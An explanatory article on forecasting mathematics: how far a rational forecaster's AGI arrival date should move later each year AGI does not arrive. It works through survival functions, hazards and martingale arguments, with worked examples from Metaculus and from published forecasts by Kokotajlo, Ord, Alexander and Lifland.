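# How much later AGI forecast dates should move when AGI does not arrive

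## Why a rational forecast date moves later while nothing happens

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. Definitions differ a good deal, but the date when such a system will first exist is uncertain under all of them, and many people publish forecasts of it. Surveys collect dates from experts, and the forecasting website Metaculus combines its members' dates into a community forecast that anyone can follow from day to day. Readers tend to take a date that moves several years earlier as a sign that the field is progressing faster than forecasters had thought, and a date that moves later as a sign of disappointment.

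Some of that movement, however, reflects only the fact that AGI has not arrived yet. A forecaster who gives AGI some chance of arriving this year has to move the expected date later if the year ends without it, even if everything else went as expected. The size of the move follows from the forecaster's own probabilities, so a reader can calculate it beforehand and subtract it. The correction matters even when the date stays the same. If a forecaster names 2045 in 2025 and again in 2030, five years of waiting should have pushed the date later, so something else must have moved it earlier.

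### A die rolled once a day

Suppose someone rolls a ten-sided die, numbered 0 to 9, once a day, and we want to know the chance of a 0 within ten days. A commenter gave this example under *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a post on whether Metaculus forecasts lag behind events. The example contains most of what one needs to understand forecasts of AGI.

Before the first roll, the chance of getting at least one 0 in ten rolls is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If the first roll is not a 0, nine rolls remain and the chance is 1 − 0.9^9, or about 61%. After further failures it falls to 57%, 52%, 47%, 41%, 34%, 27%, 19%, 10% and finally 0%. Each estimate is correct on the day it is made, and nobody could improve on it without foreseeing the rolls. Yet the estimates fall ten times in a row, by about four points on the first day and ten on the last. A run of ten rolls without a 0 happens about 35% of the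 time, so this pattern is not unusual.

Without a deadline, the forecaster instead predicts the day on which the first 0 will appear. The average wait for a 0 is ten rolls, so the forecast starts at day 10. Past rolls don't affect later ones, so after one failed roll the average wait is still ten rolls, counted from day 1, and the forecast becomes day 11.

| Rolls so far, none of them a 0 | Chance of a 0 by day 10 | Mean day of the first 0 | Mean wait still to come |
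|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | day 10 | 10 days |
| 1 | 61% | day 11 | 10 days |
| 2 | 57% | day 12 | 10 days |
| 5 | 41% | day 15 | 10 days |
| 9 | 10% | day 19 | 10 days |
| 10 | 0% | day 20 | 10 days |

As time passes without AGI, a forecaster is right both to grow steadily more doubtful that it will arrive by a given deadline and to keep moving the forecast date later.

### Describing a date forecast

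With a die everyone knows the chances. With AGI each forecaster has to supply them, and the published date is only a summary of what the forecaster believes. The full belief is a probability distribution over the arrival date, T, which is the uncertain date on which AGI, under a stated definition, first exists. The most convenient way to write that distribution down is the survival function S(t), the forecaster's probability that AGI has not arrived by date t. It starts at 1 today and falls, or at least never rises, as t moves into the future. (The name comes from medicine, where the event is usually a death.)

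The median arrival date is the date at which S(t) reaches one half, so the forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after it. The mean arrival date is the probability-weighted average of all possible dates, which equals today's date plus the whole area under the survival curve. In most AGI forecasts the mean is later than the median, because a small chance of arrival in the 2200s moves the mean a lot and the median very little. A forecaster who gives any positive probability to AGI never arriving has no finite mean, and must either use the median or take the mean over arrivals before a stated horizon. The remaining time is the reported date minus today's date, and it can move in the opposite direction from the date itself. If the date moves three months later over the course of a year, the remaining time shrinks by nine months.

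The hazard h(t) is the chance per year of arrival at t, given no arrival before t. For the die, the hazard is a constant 10% per day. The chance, seen from the start, that the first 0 falls on day 10 is lower, about 3.9%, because the nine rolls before it must all fail. A forecaster of AGI need not assume a constant hazard, and many would say it rises as the technology improves.

What happens to all this when time passes without an arrival? The forecaster strikes out the dates that have gone by and scales up the rest so that they again add up to 1. For any date t later than the present date s, the new probability that AGI will still be absent at t is

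S(t) / S(s).

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving within one year and a 60% chance of arriving within twenty. The survival probability S, the chance that AGI has not yet arrived, is then 0.95 at one year and 0.40 at twenty. If the first year passes without AGI, S at the original twenty-year mark rises to 0.40 / 0.95, or about 0.42. Dividing by 0.95 also raises S at every other future date, so the whole distribution and its mean move later. The shape of the forecaster's original curve affects only how far they move.

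A revision is the new forecast date minus the old one, so a negative revision means an earlier date. The no-arrival drift is the revision per calendar year that the forecaster's own probability distribution implies if AGI has not arrived. In the die example, this drift is one day per day.

### Why the drift is not already in the forecast

An obvious objection is that a forecaster who can tell today that their forecast date will very probably be later next year should move it today. It seems wrong to hold a belief that one expects to abandon.

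The principle behind the objection is sound. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave it the name in his title and derived it in two lines. Take a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up. H can be true together with E or true without E, so

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E).

A forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, each weighted by its likelihood. LessWrong's reference entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* notes that mathematicians call this the law of total expectation or the law of iterated expectations, and draws the corollary that absence of evidence is evidence of absence. If seeing AGI arrive this year would raise a forecaster's confidence in early arrival, then not seeing it must lower that confidence.

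But the rule constrains only the average change in the forecast. As Yudkowsky pointed out in 2007, a high chance of weak evidence in one direction must be balanced by a low chance of strong evidence in the other. On the first day of the die example, the forecast has a 10% chance of rising from 65% to 100%, or about 35 points, and a 90% chance of falling by about 3.9 points. Each move multiplied by its probability is about 3.5 points, so the expected change is zero even though the forecaster can be 90% confident that the forecast will fall.

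Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given its history, equals its present value. Another commenter under *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* explained why a rational probability must be a martingale. The probability of an event, at any time, is the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, given what one knows at that time. Averaging tomorrow's probability over everything one might learn by then gives today's probability. The mean arrival date is a martingale for the same reason, since it is the expected value of T given present knowledge. Once AGI exists, the "forecast" is by convention fixed at the actual date. The commenter also showed that log-odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement) are not a martingale. The median date is not one in general either, so it needs its own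 formulas.

The textbook random walk, in which each step is equally likely to go up or down by the same amount, is only one kind of martingale. Many martingales look nothing like it, and much of the confusion about steady revisions comes from expecting a random walk. *Your Future Self's Credences Should Be Unpredictable to You*, a post from 2022, treats the stock market as the model for a good reasoner, since traders who foresee tomorrow's opinion act on it today, and concludes that one's future changes of mind should be "completely unpredictable". A commenter objected that only the average of the possible future beliefs is fixed, and that they may otherwise be spread in any way. One of the commenter's examples was a patient with a tumour of unknown type. If the patient is alive next year, they will think it more likely that the tumour was harmless. The patient knows this now but has no reason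 to be more hopeful yet, because the evidence that would balance it is found in the futures where the patient has died.

AGI forecasts resemble the tumour case because every past forecast that anyone can study was made in a year when AGI, by the definition in use, had still not arrived. The record therefore contains all of the small moves later and none of the large jumps to the present that would have offset them, so we should expect the dates to drift later even if each forecast was perfect.

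In a rational forecast, the chance of one large rise can balance years of small declines. A commenter on *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* gave the example of someone who puts a 50% chance on an AI catastrophe, spread evenly over the next ten years, and no chance afterwards. If nothing happens, the probability must fall from 50% to zero over about 520 weeks, an average of roughly 0.096 percentage points a week. Only the catastrophe itself could move the forecast by more than one point in a week. If this person's beliefs are right, there is an even chance that their forecast will fall slightly every week for ten years.

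### The size of the drift in the mean date

The same balance, written for dates, gives the drift exactly. Let M be the mean arrival date today. Let P be the chance that AGI arrives within the coming year, and let L be the average lead by which such an arrival would beat the current mean date. (If the mean is 20 years away and arrivals within the year would come, on average, halfway through it, L is 19.5 years.) Write R for the expected revision if the year ends without AGI. Since today's mean is the average of the dates the forecaster may hold in a year's time,

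M = P × (M − L) + (1 − P) × (M + R),

and solving for R gives

R = P × L / (1 − P).

For the die, P is 0.1. L is 9 days, because a 0 on day 1 would come nine days before the forecast of day 10. The formula gives 0.9 / 0.9, or one day, which matches the table.

If a forecaster puts the mean 20 years away and gives AGI a 5% chance this year, L is 19.5 years and R is 0.05 × 19.5 / 0.95, about 1.0 year. The forecast date moves a year later for each year that passes, so AGI stays 20 years away. This follows from the distribution, though an outsider might be reminded of the old joke about technologies that are always twenty years away and suspect that the forecaster never learns. The assumption that arrivals within the year come halfway through it makes little difference. The drift would be 1.05 years if they all came at the start of January and 1.00 if they all came at the end of December.

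Another forecaster might put the mean 50 years away and give AGI only a 0.5% chance of arriving this year. L is then 49.5 years, and R is 0.005 × 49.5 / 0.995, or about 0.25. This forecaster's date should move later by about three months a year, and the remaining time should shrink from 50 years to 49.25. The more distant forecast has the smaller drift because the chance of arrival this year is ten times lower, while the lead is only two and a half times greater. Calculating the drift therefore requires the near-term probability as well as the mean date. Both must come from the same forecaster and use the same definition of AGI, or they will not belong to one distribution.

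Suppose the first forecaster tries to allow for the drift in advance by moving the date today from 20 years away to 21. There is a 95% chance that AGI does not arrive within the year, in which case the date will need no change next year. In the other 5% of cases, the date moves about 20.5 years earlier. The average revision is therefore about one year earlier. The forecaster has avoided a likely delay next year by giving a date that is too late on average, which breaks the rule the change was meant to follow. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) makes the corresponding point about deadline questions, that forecasters who anticipate the decline by going straight to 0 or 1 end up overconfident.

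R is still exact when the forecaster learns other things during the year, if it is read as an average over all the ways the year could end without AGI. In some of those years, a new system turns out better than expected and the date moves earlier. In others, progress stalls and the date moves later by more than R. Readers usually want to know which of these happened, and the net revision shows this. It is the observed revision minus the no-arrival drift over the same period. If a forecaster in the first case keeps the same date for a year, the net revision is about one year earlier.

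A forecast date can keep moving later for many years even if the forecaster has made no mistake. If a forecaster gives AGI a constant 5% chance each year, the probability of ten successive years without it is 0.95^10, or about 60%. That forecaster should think it more likely than not that the date will move later ten times in a row and end up ten years beyond where it began. But large movements can only be so likely. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains the limit for probabilities in a 2023 essay on predictable updating about AI risk: someone at 1% should think it no more than 50% likely that they will ever reach 2%, and no more than 10% likely that they will ever reach 10%. The same bound holds for any martingale that cannot go below zero, which includes the mean arrival date counted in years from a fixed starting day. A forecaster who starts with a mean 20 years out should therefore give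 at most a 50% chance to that date ever reaching the 40-year mark. With a constant 5% hazard, the chance is about 36%, the probability of twenty years without AGI. A date that has receded to two or three times its original distance therefore reflects slightly badly on the forecaster who set it, but five years of steady slippage by the computed amount does not.

### The dispute over steady updating

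Forecasters had long known about this effect, and lowered their numbers now and then "for the passage of time", but it became a subject of argument in 2022. That March, in his prediction-market column *Mantic Monday 3/14/22*, Scott Alexander (2022) discussed a Metaculus question on whether Kyiv would fall to Russian forces by April. The forecast had dropped from 69% to 14% in two weeks, falling nearly every day. He reasoned that a stock that fell for twenty days in a row would astonish investors, since by the tenth day someone should have noticed the pattern and bet on it continuing. He wondered whether Metaculus's method of averaging old and new predictions made the forecast slow to update. But Polymarket, where people trade on outcomes for money, had shown a similar slide in the chance that Zelensky would no longer be president on 22 April, from 63% to 20%.

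Alexander considered four other explanations. Good news for Ukraine might have happened to arrive every day. Russia might have been weak all along, with the evidence emerging gradually, although he thought people should then have expected more of the same. Forecasters may have been too slow to change their minds, or too quick because effective Ukrainian propaganda swayed them. A reader suggested a fifth explanation by comparing the forecast to the chance that a given nucleus of iodine-131, a radioactive isotope, will have decayed by 1 April. That chance also falls each day the nucleus survives, then jumps to 100% if it decays. Alexander added the comment to his column as a good point.

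The iodine answer shows that a rational forecaster's estimate can fall steadily, but it only partly explains this fall. If the danger to Kyiv had been constant from 28 February to 1 April, a forecast of 69% with 32 days left should have fallen to about 48% with 18 days left. It fell to 14%. Elapsed time therefore accounts for about 21 of the 55 points. The other 34 require real news about the war, a danger concentrated in the first days of the invasion, or one of the faults on Alexander's list. The same calculation for Zelensky gives about 52%, but traders paid 20%. Alexander also concedes too much when he compares forecasts with stocks, because stock prices can drift predictably too. A commenter under *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* gave the example of a company whose shares trade at $100 when another firm offers $200. The price jumps to about $170, then rises gradually towards $200 as the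 date of the deal approaches, unless the deal collapses and the price drops back to $100. Investors can predict the gradual rise but can't profit from it on average.

Two months later, Yudkowsky commented directly on AGI. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) quotes his remarks on a Metaculus question about a weak form of AGI. In his view, a slightly better Bayesian watches other people update slowly in predictable directions, but made the same update years earlier, so that the rest of his own life can be "a random epistemic walk like a sane person with self-respect". He wondered whether a prediction of Metaculus's forecast three years from then might be saner than its current forecast.

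Forecasters moved their dates sharply earlier after the release of Gato, a single system that could both play games and handle text. David Johnston, who forecast on the question, commented on Jotto999's post that his date had been 2034 when the community's was 2042, and that Gato led him to move it to 2026. He had doubted that anyone would bother to combine those abilities in one system, and Gato removed that doubt. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, agreed with Yudkowsky that Metaculus forecasters should have updated sooner, because Gato only combined components that researchers had published over the previous few years. Johnston and Kokotajlo disagree about what was already knowable in 2021, which no theorem about martingales can settle.

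As a general rule, though, the random walk is wrong, as Lewis argues, naming both Alexander and Yudkowsky. Rationality requires only that today's forecast equal the expected value of the future one, and the possible future forecasts can be spread unevenly around that value. Deadline questions are the clearest case, but Lewis argues that this unevenness is much more common and extends to many forecasts of quantities and dates. His main example is the French presidential election of 2022, where the passage of time is not itself evidence because the date of the vote is fixed. In January of that year he would have given Macron a 60% chance of winning. If that number reflects the balance of evidence so far, the next piece of evidence is more likely to favour Macron than not, and might raise the forecast to 63%, while a surprise the other way might cut it to 54%. For these figures to average out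 to 60%, the rise has to be twice as likely as the fall. A forecaster who starts out favouring the eventual winner will therefore tend to make a series of small updates in one direction, which will look like slowness in hindsight.

Lewis allows that some forecasters may be slow. He thinks the way to find out is to check many questions for calibration (whether things given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time) and to see whether later forecasts on a question are more underconfident than earlier ones. A commenter under his essay accepted the mathematics but defended part of Yudkowsky's complaint. The commenter argued that sluggish updating is common and that a sluggish forecaster is more likely than a correct one to produce a predictable trail, so the trail is some evidence of sluggishness. The commenter suggested odds of about two to one, but admitted making the number up. On those odds,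 a reader who began undecided would end up two-thirds confident that the forecaster was slow.

The logic of this is hard to fault, but the odds cannot be the same for every question. If the die never comes up 0, correct and sluggish forecasters both lower their forecasts ten times in a row, so the direction of the moves barely helps to tell them apart, and the odds are close to one to one. The size of the moves is more useful, because after the first failed roll the correct forecaster goes from 65% to 61%, and the sluggish one perhaps only to 63%. Similarly, both would move an AGI date later while AGI fails to arrive, but the sluggish one would move it too little. (On Metaculus as a whole, one day's change has only a slight measured tendency to continue into the next.) Judging whether a forecaster is sluggish therefore requires knowing how far the date should have moved.

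The date on the question that provoked Yudkowsky was moving earlier, a difference that neither he nor Lewis dwelt on. Elapsed time pushes a date later, so it cannot justify a run of revisions to earlier dates. The news behind those revisions had to outweigh this drift before the published dates could move earlier at all.

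## Reading the expected drift off a published forecast

The formula R = P × L / (1 − P) applies to a mean date, but few forecasters publish one. Most give a median year, some give a range or a whole curve, and many give the chance that AGI will arrive by a certain year. Each of these changes at a different rate while AGI fails to arrive. To calculate that rate, a reader needs today's hazard and usually one more fact about the forecaster's distribution.

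Today's hazard comes from the forecaster's chance of arrival in the near future. If that chance is p over the next n years, the average hazard over the period is

h = −ln(1 − p) / n,

where ln is the natural logarithm. A 5% chance within one year makes a hazard of 5.1% per year. A 28% chance within three years makes 10.9% per year, not 28/3 or 9.3%, because the risk in the later years applies only to futures in which AGI is still absent.

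### The mean date

Engineers have long studied the same problem for machine parts, where the question is how much longer a part will last given that it still works. Gupta and Bradley (2008), in *On Representing the Mean Residual Life in Terms of the Failure Rate*, write the mean remaining time m(s) as the area under the survival curve beyond the present date s, divided by S(s). Its rate of change is

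m′(s) = h(s) × m(s) − 1.

The −1 is the year that has gone by. The other term comes from the division: S(s) shrinks by a fraction h(s) per year, so everything divided by it grows by the same fraction. The mean date is s + m(s), and adding the year back leaves

drift of the mean date = h(s) × m(s).

For the forecaster with a mean 20 years away and a 5% chance of AGI this year, that gives 0.051 × 20, or about 1.03 years per year, which matches the earlier calculation.

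*Limiting Behaviour of the Mean Residual Life* credits the statistician Muth with observing in 1977 that the hazard depends only on the present moment, while the mean remaining time depends on the whole future. To calculate the drift of a mean AGI date, a reader therefore has to trust the forecaster's view of the 2200s as well as of next year.

### The median and other percentiles

The logarithm of the survival probability falls by h(t) per year, so the hazards of all the years between now and the median date Q must add up to ln 2, or about 0.69. (For the 75th percentile the total is 1.39, and for the 25th it is 0.29.)

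When a year passes without AGI, that year's hazard drops out of the sum. The total still has to be 0.69, so the median must move far enough into the future to pick up the missing amount there, where each extra year adds h(Q). Hence

drift of the median date = h(s) / h(Q),

today's hazard over the hazard at the forecast date. The same formula holds for any other fixed percentile, with Q as that percentile's date.

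A forecaster whose hazard is 3% per year now and 6% at the median should move the median half a year later for every year that passes without AGI. If the hazard is 6% now and 3% at the median, the median should move two years later for every year that passes, so the remaining time grows. The drift depends only on the ratio of the two hazards, not on how far away the median is.

### The probability of arrival by a deadline

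Let P be the forecaster's probability that AGI will arrive by a fixed date D. Then 1 − P is S(D) / S(s), and since S(s) shrinks by a fraction h(s) per year, 1 − P grows by that fraction. P therefore falls at the rate

h(s) × (1 − P).

Suppose a forecaster with a constant hazard gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years. The hazard is 0.69 / 10, or 6.9% per year, and P, the probability of AGI by that original date, initially falls by about 3.5 percentage points a year. After one year without AGI, P is 1 − 0.5^0.9, or 46.4%. The drop of 3.6 points is slightly more than the starting rate because 1 − P grows during the year. P is 29% after five years without AGI and 7% after nine.

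The earlier rule, S(t) / S(s), is exact for whole years. In the example, the chance of arrival during the first year was 6.7%, so after a year without AGI the chance of no arrival by the original median date is 0.5 / 0.933, or 0.536. This leaves a 46.4% chance of arrival by that date, as before.

| Published number | Change per year without AGI | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean date | later by h(s) × m(s) years | today's hazard, mean remaining time |
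| Median or other percentile Q | later by h(s) / h(Q) years | today's hazard, hazard at Q |
| Probability P by a fixed deadline | lower by h(s) × (1 − P) | today's hazard, P |
| Most likely year | none until that year is over | nothing further |

The most likely year, or mode (last row), is the peak of the distribution. Dividing all the remaining probabilities by the same number leaves the peak where it was, so a forecaster who names a mode has no reason to move it just because AGI hasn't arrived yet. Comparing an old mode with a new median therefore shows a revision that the forecaster didn't make. Several newspapers compared the old modal year from the scenario *AI 2027*, which was 2027, with new median dates and reported the difference as a delay, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a reply to that coverage by AI Futures Project, the forecasting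 group behind the scenario.

### A shortcut that needs only percentiles

The hazard at the median is hard to read off a chart, and the formulas above describe the drift at one moment rather than over several years. Fortunately, one can often avoid hazards altogether. Imagine a hundred equally likely futures in order of arrival date. If AGI has not arrived by the date of the 28th, 72 futures remain, and the middle of those is another 36 along, at the old 64th. In general, once the forecaster has outlived the q-th percentile of the old distribution,

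new median = old (1 + q)/2 percentile,

with q written as a fraction. Other percentiles follow in the same way. The new upper quartile, for example, is the old q + 0.75 × (1 − q) percentile.

The shortcut is exact over any length of time, but it assumes the forecaster has learned nothing except that AGI has not arrived. It also requires the date of the old percentile, which forecasters may not have published.

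### Kokotajlo's distribution by presidential term

Early in 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord used the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors of *AI 2027*, to argue that even people famous for expecting AI soon are very uncertain about the date. The forecast concerned an AI system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its peak was in 2028, its median in 2030, and its 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divided it by US presidential term:

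| Period | Chance of arrival | Running total at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Present term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| Later | 24% | 100% |

Suppose January 2029 comes without such a system. Kokotajlo's forecast gave a 28% chance of one by then, so his new median is halfway through the remaining 72%, at the old 64th percentile. The running total reaches 63% in January 2033, which puts the 64th percentile early that year. If the 13 points of the following term fall evenly over its four years, one point takes about 0.3 years and the new median is in May; if the hazard is constant within the term, it is in April. Rounding matters a little more, because each of Ord's percentages could be off by half a point, which allows anything from February to August.

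The distance the median has moved is less certain, because the old median lies in the middle of a term, 22 points into the 35 that the term holds. Spreading those 35 points evenly puts the old median in July 2031, and assuming a constant hazard within the term puts it in March 2031. AI Futures Project records the median Kokotajlo held in January 2026 as December 2030. Both interpolations are too late because his probability per year falls quickly during the term. A straight-line decline from about 14 points a year at the start to a little over 3 at the end would put the median where he put it. It would also lead smoothly into the next term, which holds 13 points.

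The median moves from December 2030 to the spring of 2033, or about 2.4 years over three years of waiting. Someone who started from the evenly interpolated date would get only 1.8 years. Someone who saw only "2030" and took it to mean the middle of the year, as the AI Futures Project does when charting old forecasts, would get about 2.9. These estimates differ by more than a year only because they start from different old medians, so it is worth finding the forecaster's exact median before interpolating.

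Kokotajlo's hazards show the same pattern in more detail. They average about 11% per year up to January 2029, 17% in the next term and 11% in the one after. While today's date is in the first period and the median is in the second, the median should recede by 11/17 of a year, or about eight months, per year. In 2029, today's date would be in the 17% period and the median in the 11% one, so the median would begin to recede by about a year and a half per year. A forecaster with this distribution should therefore expect the median to recede faster if the late 2020s pass without AGI.

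If AGI has not arrived by January 2033, the new median would be the old 81.5th percentile. That date is after January 2037 and before the old 90th percentile, which Ord gives only as some time after 2050. Interpolation can't reliably narrow the range much further.

Deadline probabilities avoid this difficulty because updating them requires no assumption about what happens within a term. If AGI has not arrived by January 2029, the chance of arrival by January 2033 falls from 63% to 35/72, or 49%, and the chance by January 2037 falls from 76% to 48/72, or 67%.

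Kokotajlo revised his forecast within months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved the group's medians for this milestone about 1.5 years earlier, some three months after the January forecast. At two thirds of a year per year, three months of waiting should have moved his median about two months later, so relative to that expected drift, the revision was about 1.7 years. The correction is small because the interval was short and the news was large. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them, including Kokotajlo, now thought that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. That is a different milestone, but the January distribution is plainly no longer his view.

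### Ord's distribution and the trouble with long tails

Ord gave his own distribution for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and could double the rate of scientific and technological progress. He put about a one in five chance on it arriving in the next five years, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

If AGI has not arrived after five years, Ord's 20th percentile has passed and his new median is the old 60th percentile. He did not publish a 60th percentile, so the reader has to estimate it from the median, 12 years away, and the 90th percentile, 100 years away. Spreading the probability evenly between those dates puts it in 2060. That can't be right, because it makes arrival as likely in any year of the 2110s as in 2039. If probability instead kept accumulating after 2038 as fast as it does between 2031 and 2038, when it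 rises 30 points in seven years, the 60th percentile would be in 2040. As long as Ord's probability per year only declines after 2031, the 60th percentile lies between 2040 and 2060.

A more natural curve spreads the probability evenly over equal ratios of waiting time, so that the period from 12 to 24 years away gets as much as the period from 24 to 48. This puts the 60th percentile about 20 years away, in 2046. If transformative AI had not arrived by 2031, Ord's median would then move about eight years later, and would be 15 years away instead of the 12 it was in 2026. This is only one plausible curve, though, and the published numbers are consistent with a drift of between 2 and 22 years.

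Publishing one more percentile would remove most of that uncertainty. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If 2027 ends without it, the new median is the old 62.5th percentile, halfway in probability between the old median and upper quartile. The same bounding argument puts the new median 3.5 to 5.5 years after the old one, in the late 2030s. The range is narrow because the upper quartile is only 11 years after the old median. The forecast moves by more than the wait that causes the change because Alexander put a quarter of his probability on AGI arriving by 2027.

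Many forecasters publish only the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. If the 10th percentile date passes without AGI, the new median is the old 55th percentile. That is 5 of the 40 percentage points between the old median and the 90th percentile, so if the probability per year falls after the old median, the new median is at most an eighth of the way from the old one to the 90th percentile date. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave such figures in August for an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

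| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Latest new median if the 10th percentile date passes without arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | March 2028 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | August 2031 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | February 2035 |

The published figures give Kokotajlo's drift to within four months, which is precise enough for most purposes, but they leave a five-year range for Lifland's. Lifland's tail is no less reasonable, though readers need his full curve to work out what he should forecast in June 2027 if AGI has not arrived.

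Lifland and colleagues also say that these three forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies hold AI back for a year, the absence of AGI that year is not the usual evidence for a later date. So if January 2027 arrives after a long pause, the forecast has not really passed its 10th percentile, and the shortcut would move the median too far.

### Why a rational median can be expected to move

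A rational forecaster may expect the median AGI date to move on average, even after counting the small chance of immediate arrival, although the mean date is a martingale.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving in 2030, a 35% chance of arriving in 2040, and a 25% chance of arriving in 2100. The median is 2040 and the mean is 2051. If AGI arrives in 2030, both become 2030. If it doesn't, the probability of 2040 rises to 58%, so the median stays at 2040 and the mean moves to 2065. The expected new mean is 0.4 × 2030 + 0.6 × 2065 = 2051, the same as the current mean. The expected new median is 0.4 × 2030 + 0.6 × 2040 = 2036. The forecaster should therefore expect the median to move four years earlier on average, and could avoid this only by reporting a false median today.

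Conservation of expected evidence constrains averages, but not medians. A median is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches one half, regardless of how far away the dates on either side are.

Under a constant hazard, the median date instead moves later on average. With a hazard of 10% per year, the mean remaining time is ten years and the median is ln 2 / 0.1, or 6.9 years. As long as AGI does not arrive, the median date moves later by one year per year. Arrival would bring it forward by 6.9 years, which at a 10% hazard averages 0.69 years per year. The expected drift is therefore 0.31 years later per year. Every constant hazard gives the same figure, because the median remaining time is inversely proportional to the hazard.

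The 0.31 also follows from comparing where the forecast starts and ends. The median starts 6.9 years out. When AGI arrives, the forecast becomes the actual date, which on average is ten years from the start. So the forecast must move later by an average of 3.1 years over an average wait of ten, or 0.31 years per year.

For a general distribution the expected change in the median, with possible arrival included, is

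h(s) / h(Q) − h(s) × (Q − s)

years per year. It is positive when the hazard at the median is low compared with one over the remaining time, and negative when the hazard has risen steeply by then.

A reader should still make the same correction to a published series, because every published AGI date comes from a world where AGI had not yet arrived. The benchmark for a median is therefore h(s) / h(Q), which is one year per year under a constant hazard. The figure of 0.31 would be right only for someone averaging over many forecasts of many technologies, including those that had arrived. A critic who faults a forecaster because the median's movement was predictable is applying a theorem about means to a median.

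### Which number to use

A forecaster's probabilities for several fixed dates, including one close to the present, are more useful than a list of percentiles. A reader can calculate their expected drift exactly, as the Kokotajlo figures show, and can also estimate percentiles from them. A list of percentiles is almost as useful if it includes one or two between the median and the 90th.

If there is only one date to follow, the median is better than the mean. Statisticians face a similar choice when a study of lifetimes ends before all the patients have died or all the machines have failed, which makes the mean remaining life difficult or impossible to estimate. *Estimation of mean residual life* (2017) describes the median and other percentiles as natural substitutes because they don't depend on the entire right-hand tail. In AGI forecasting that tail is mostly guesswork, and nobody has evidence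 that could settle its shape. Ord gives a 10% chance that AGI arrives more than 100 years from now. If arrivals in that group come after 150 years on average, they contribute 15 years to his mean. If they come after 1,000 years, they contribute 100. His median would be 2038 either way, but at his present hazard of roughly 3.5% per year, the extra 85 years would make the mean date move later by about 3 more years for each year that AGI does not arrive.

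If a forecaster thinks AGI may never arrive, conditioning on arrival before 2100 keeps the mean finite but changes the drift. A small chance of never leaves the median finite at first, but not indefinitely. With 10% on never, the shortcut fails once the 80th-percentile date has passed without AGI, because the new median would be the old 90th percentile, which has no date.

But a median year alone doesn't determine the drift. Suppose two forecasters both give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years. The first assumes a constant hazard of 6.9% a year, so her median should move a full year later for each year without AGI. The second gives AGI only a 1% chance of arriving this year but expects the hazard to reach 15% a year by the median date, so a year without AGI should move his median less than a month later. If both leave their median date unchanged after that year, she has in effect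 moved her forecast a year earlier, while he has hardly changed his.

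## How the assumed hazard changes the size of the drift

The five textbook distributions below all put the median ten years away, but their drifts range from almost zero to two years per year of waiting. Here t is the wait in years, and an "empty year" is one that ends without AGI.

| Distribution of the wait | S(t) | Hazard today | Hazard at the median | Change in median after one empty year | After five |
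|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, shape 2 | 0.5^((t/10)²) | 0% | 13.9% | +0.05 years | +1.2 years |
| Lognormal, sigma 1 | 1 − Φ(ln(t/10)) | 0% | 8.0% | +0.13 | +3.6 |
| Uniform over 20 years | 1 − t/20 | 5% | 10% | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| Exponential | 0.5^(t/10) | 6.9% | 6.9% | +1.0 | +5.0 |
| Lomax, shape 1 | 10/(10 + t) | 10% | 5% | +2.0 | +10.0 |

(Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so in the lognormal row the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve.)

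With shape 2, the Weibull hazard grows in proportion to the time elapsed, from 1.4% per year after one year to 6.9% after five and 13.9% after ten. A first year without AGI removes only about 0.7% of accumulated hazard, which the higher rate around year ten makes up in less than three weeks.

The lognormal hazard also starts at zero, but it climbs faster, peaks at 8.4% after about six years and then declines. Five years without AGI remove more hazard than in the Weibull case, and the years after the median replace it more slowly. The lognormal forecast therefore drifts less than the uniform one over one year but more over five.

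Under the uniform distribution, each of the next 20 years has a 5% chance of AGI, as seen from today. The median is the midpoint of the remaining years, so each year without AGI moves it half a year later. The exponential has a constant hazard, like repeated rolls of a die, so each such year moves the median one year later. The Lomax hazard starts at 10% a year and halves by the original median, so each year without AGI moves the median two years later. After five such years, the median is fifteen years away instead of ten.

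A reader can estimate the drift of the median from a chart of yearly probabilities by taking half the ratio of this year's probability to the median year's. The ratio is halved because only half the probability remains at the median, so the hazard there is twice the probability that the forecaster now gives to that year. In the Lomax row, the two probabilities are about 10% and 2.5%, a ratio of four, so the drift is about two.

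### The earthquake question

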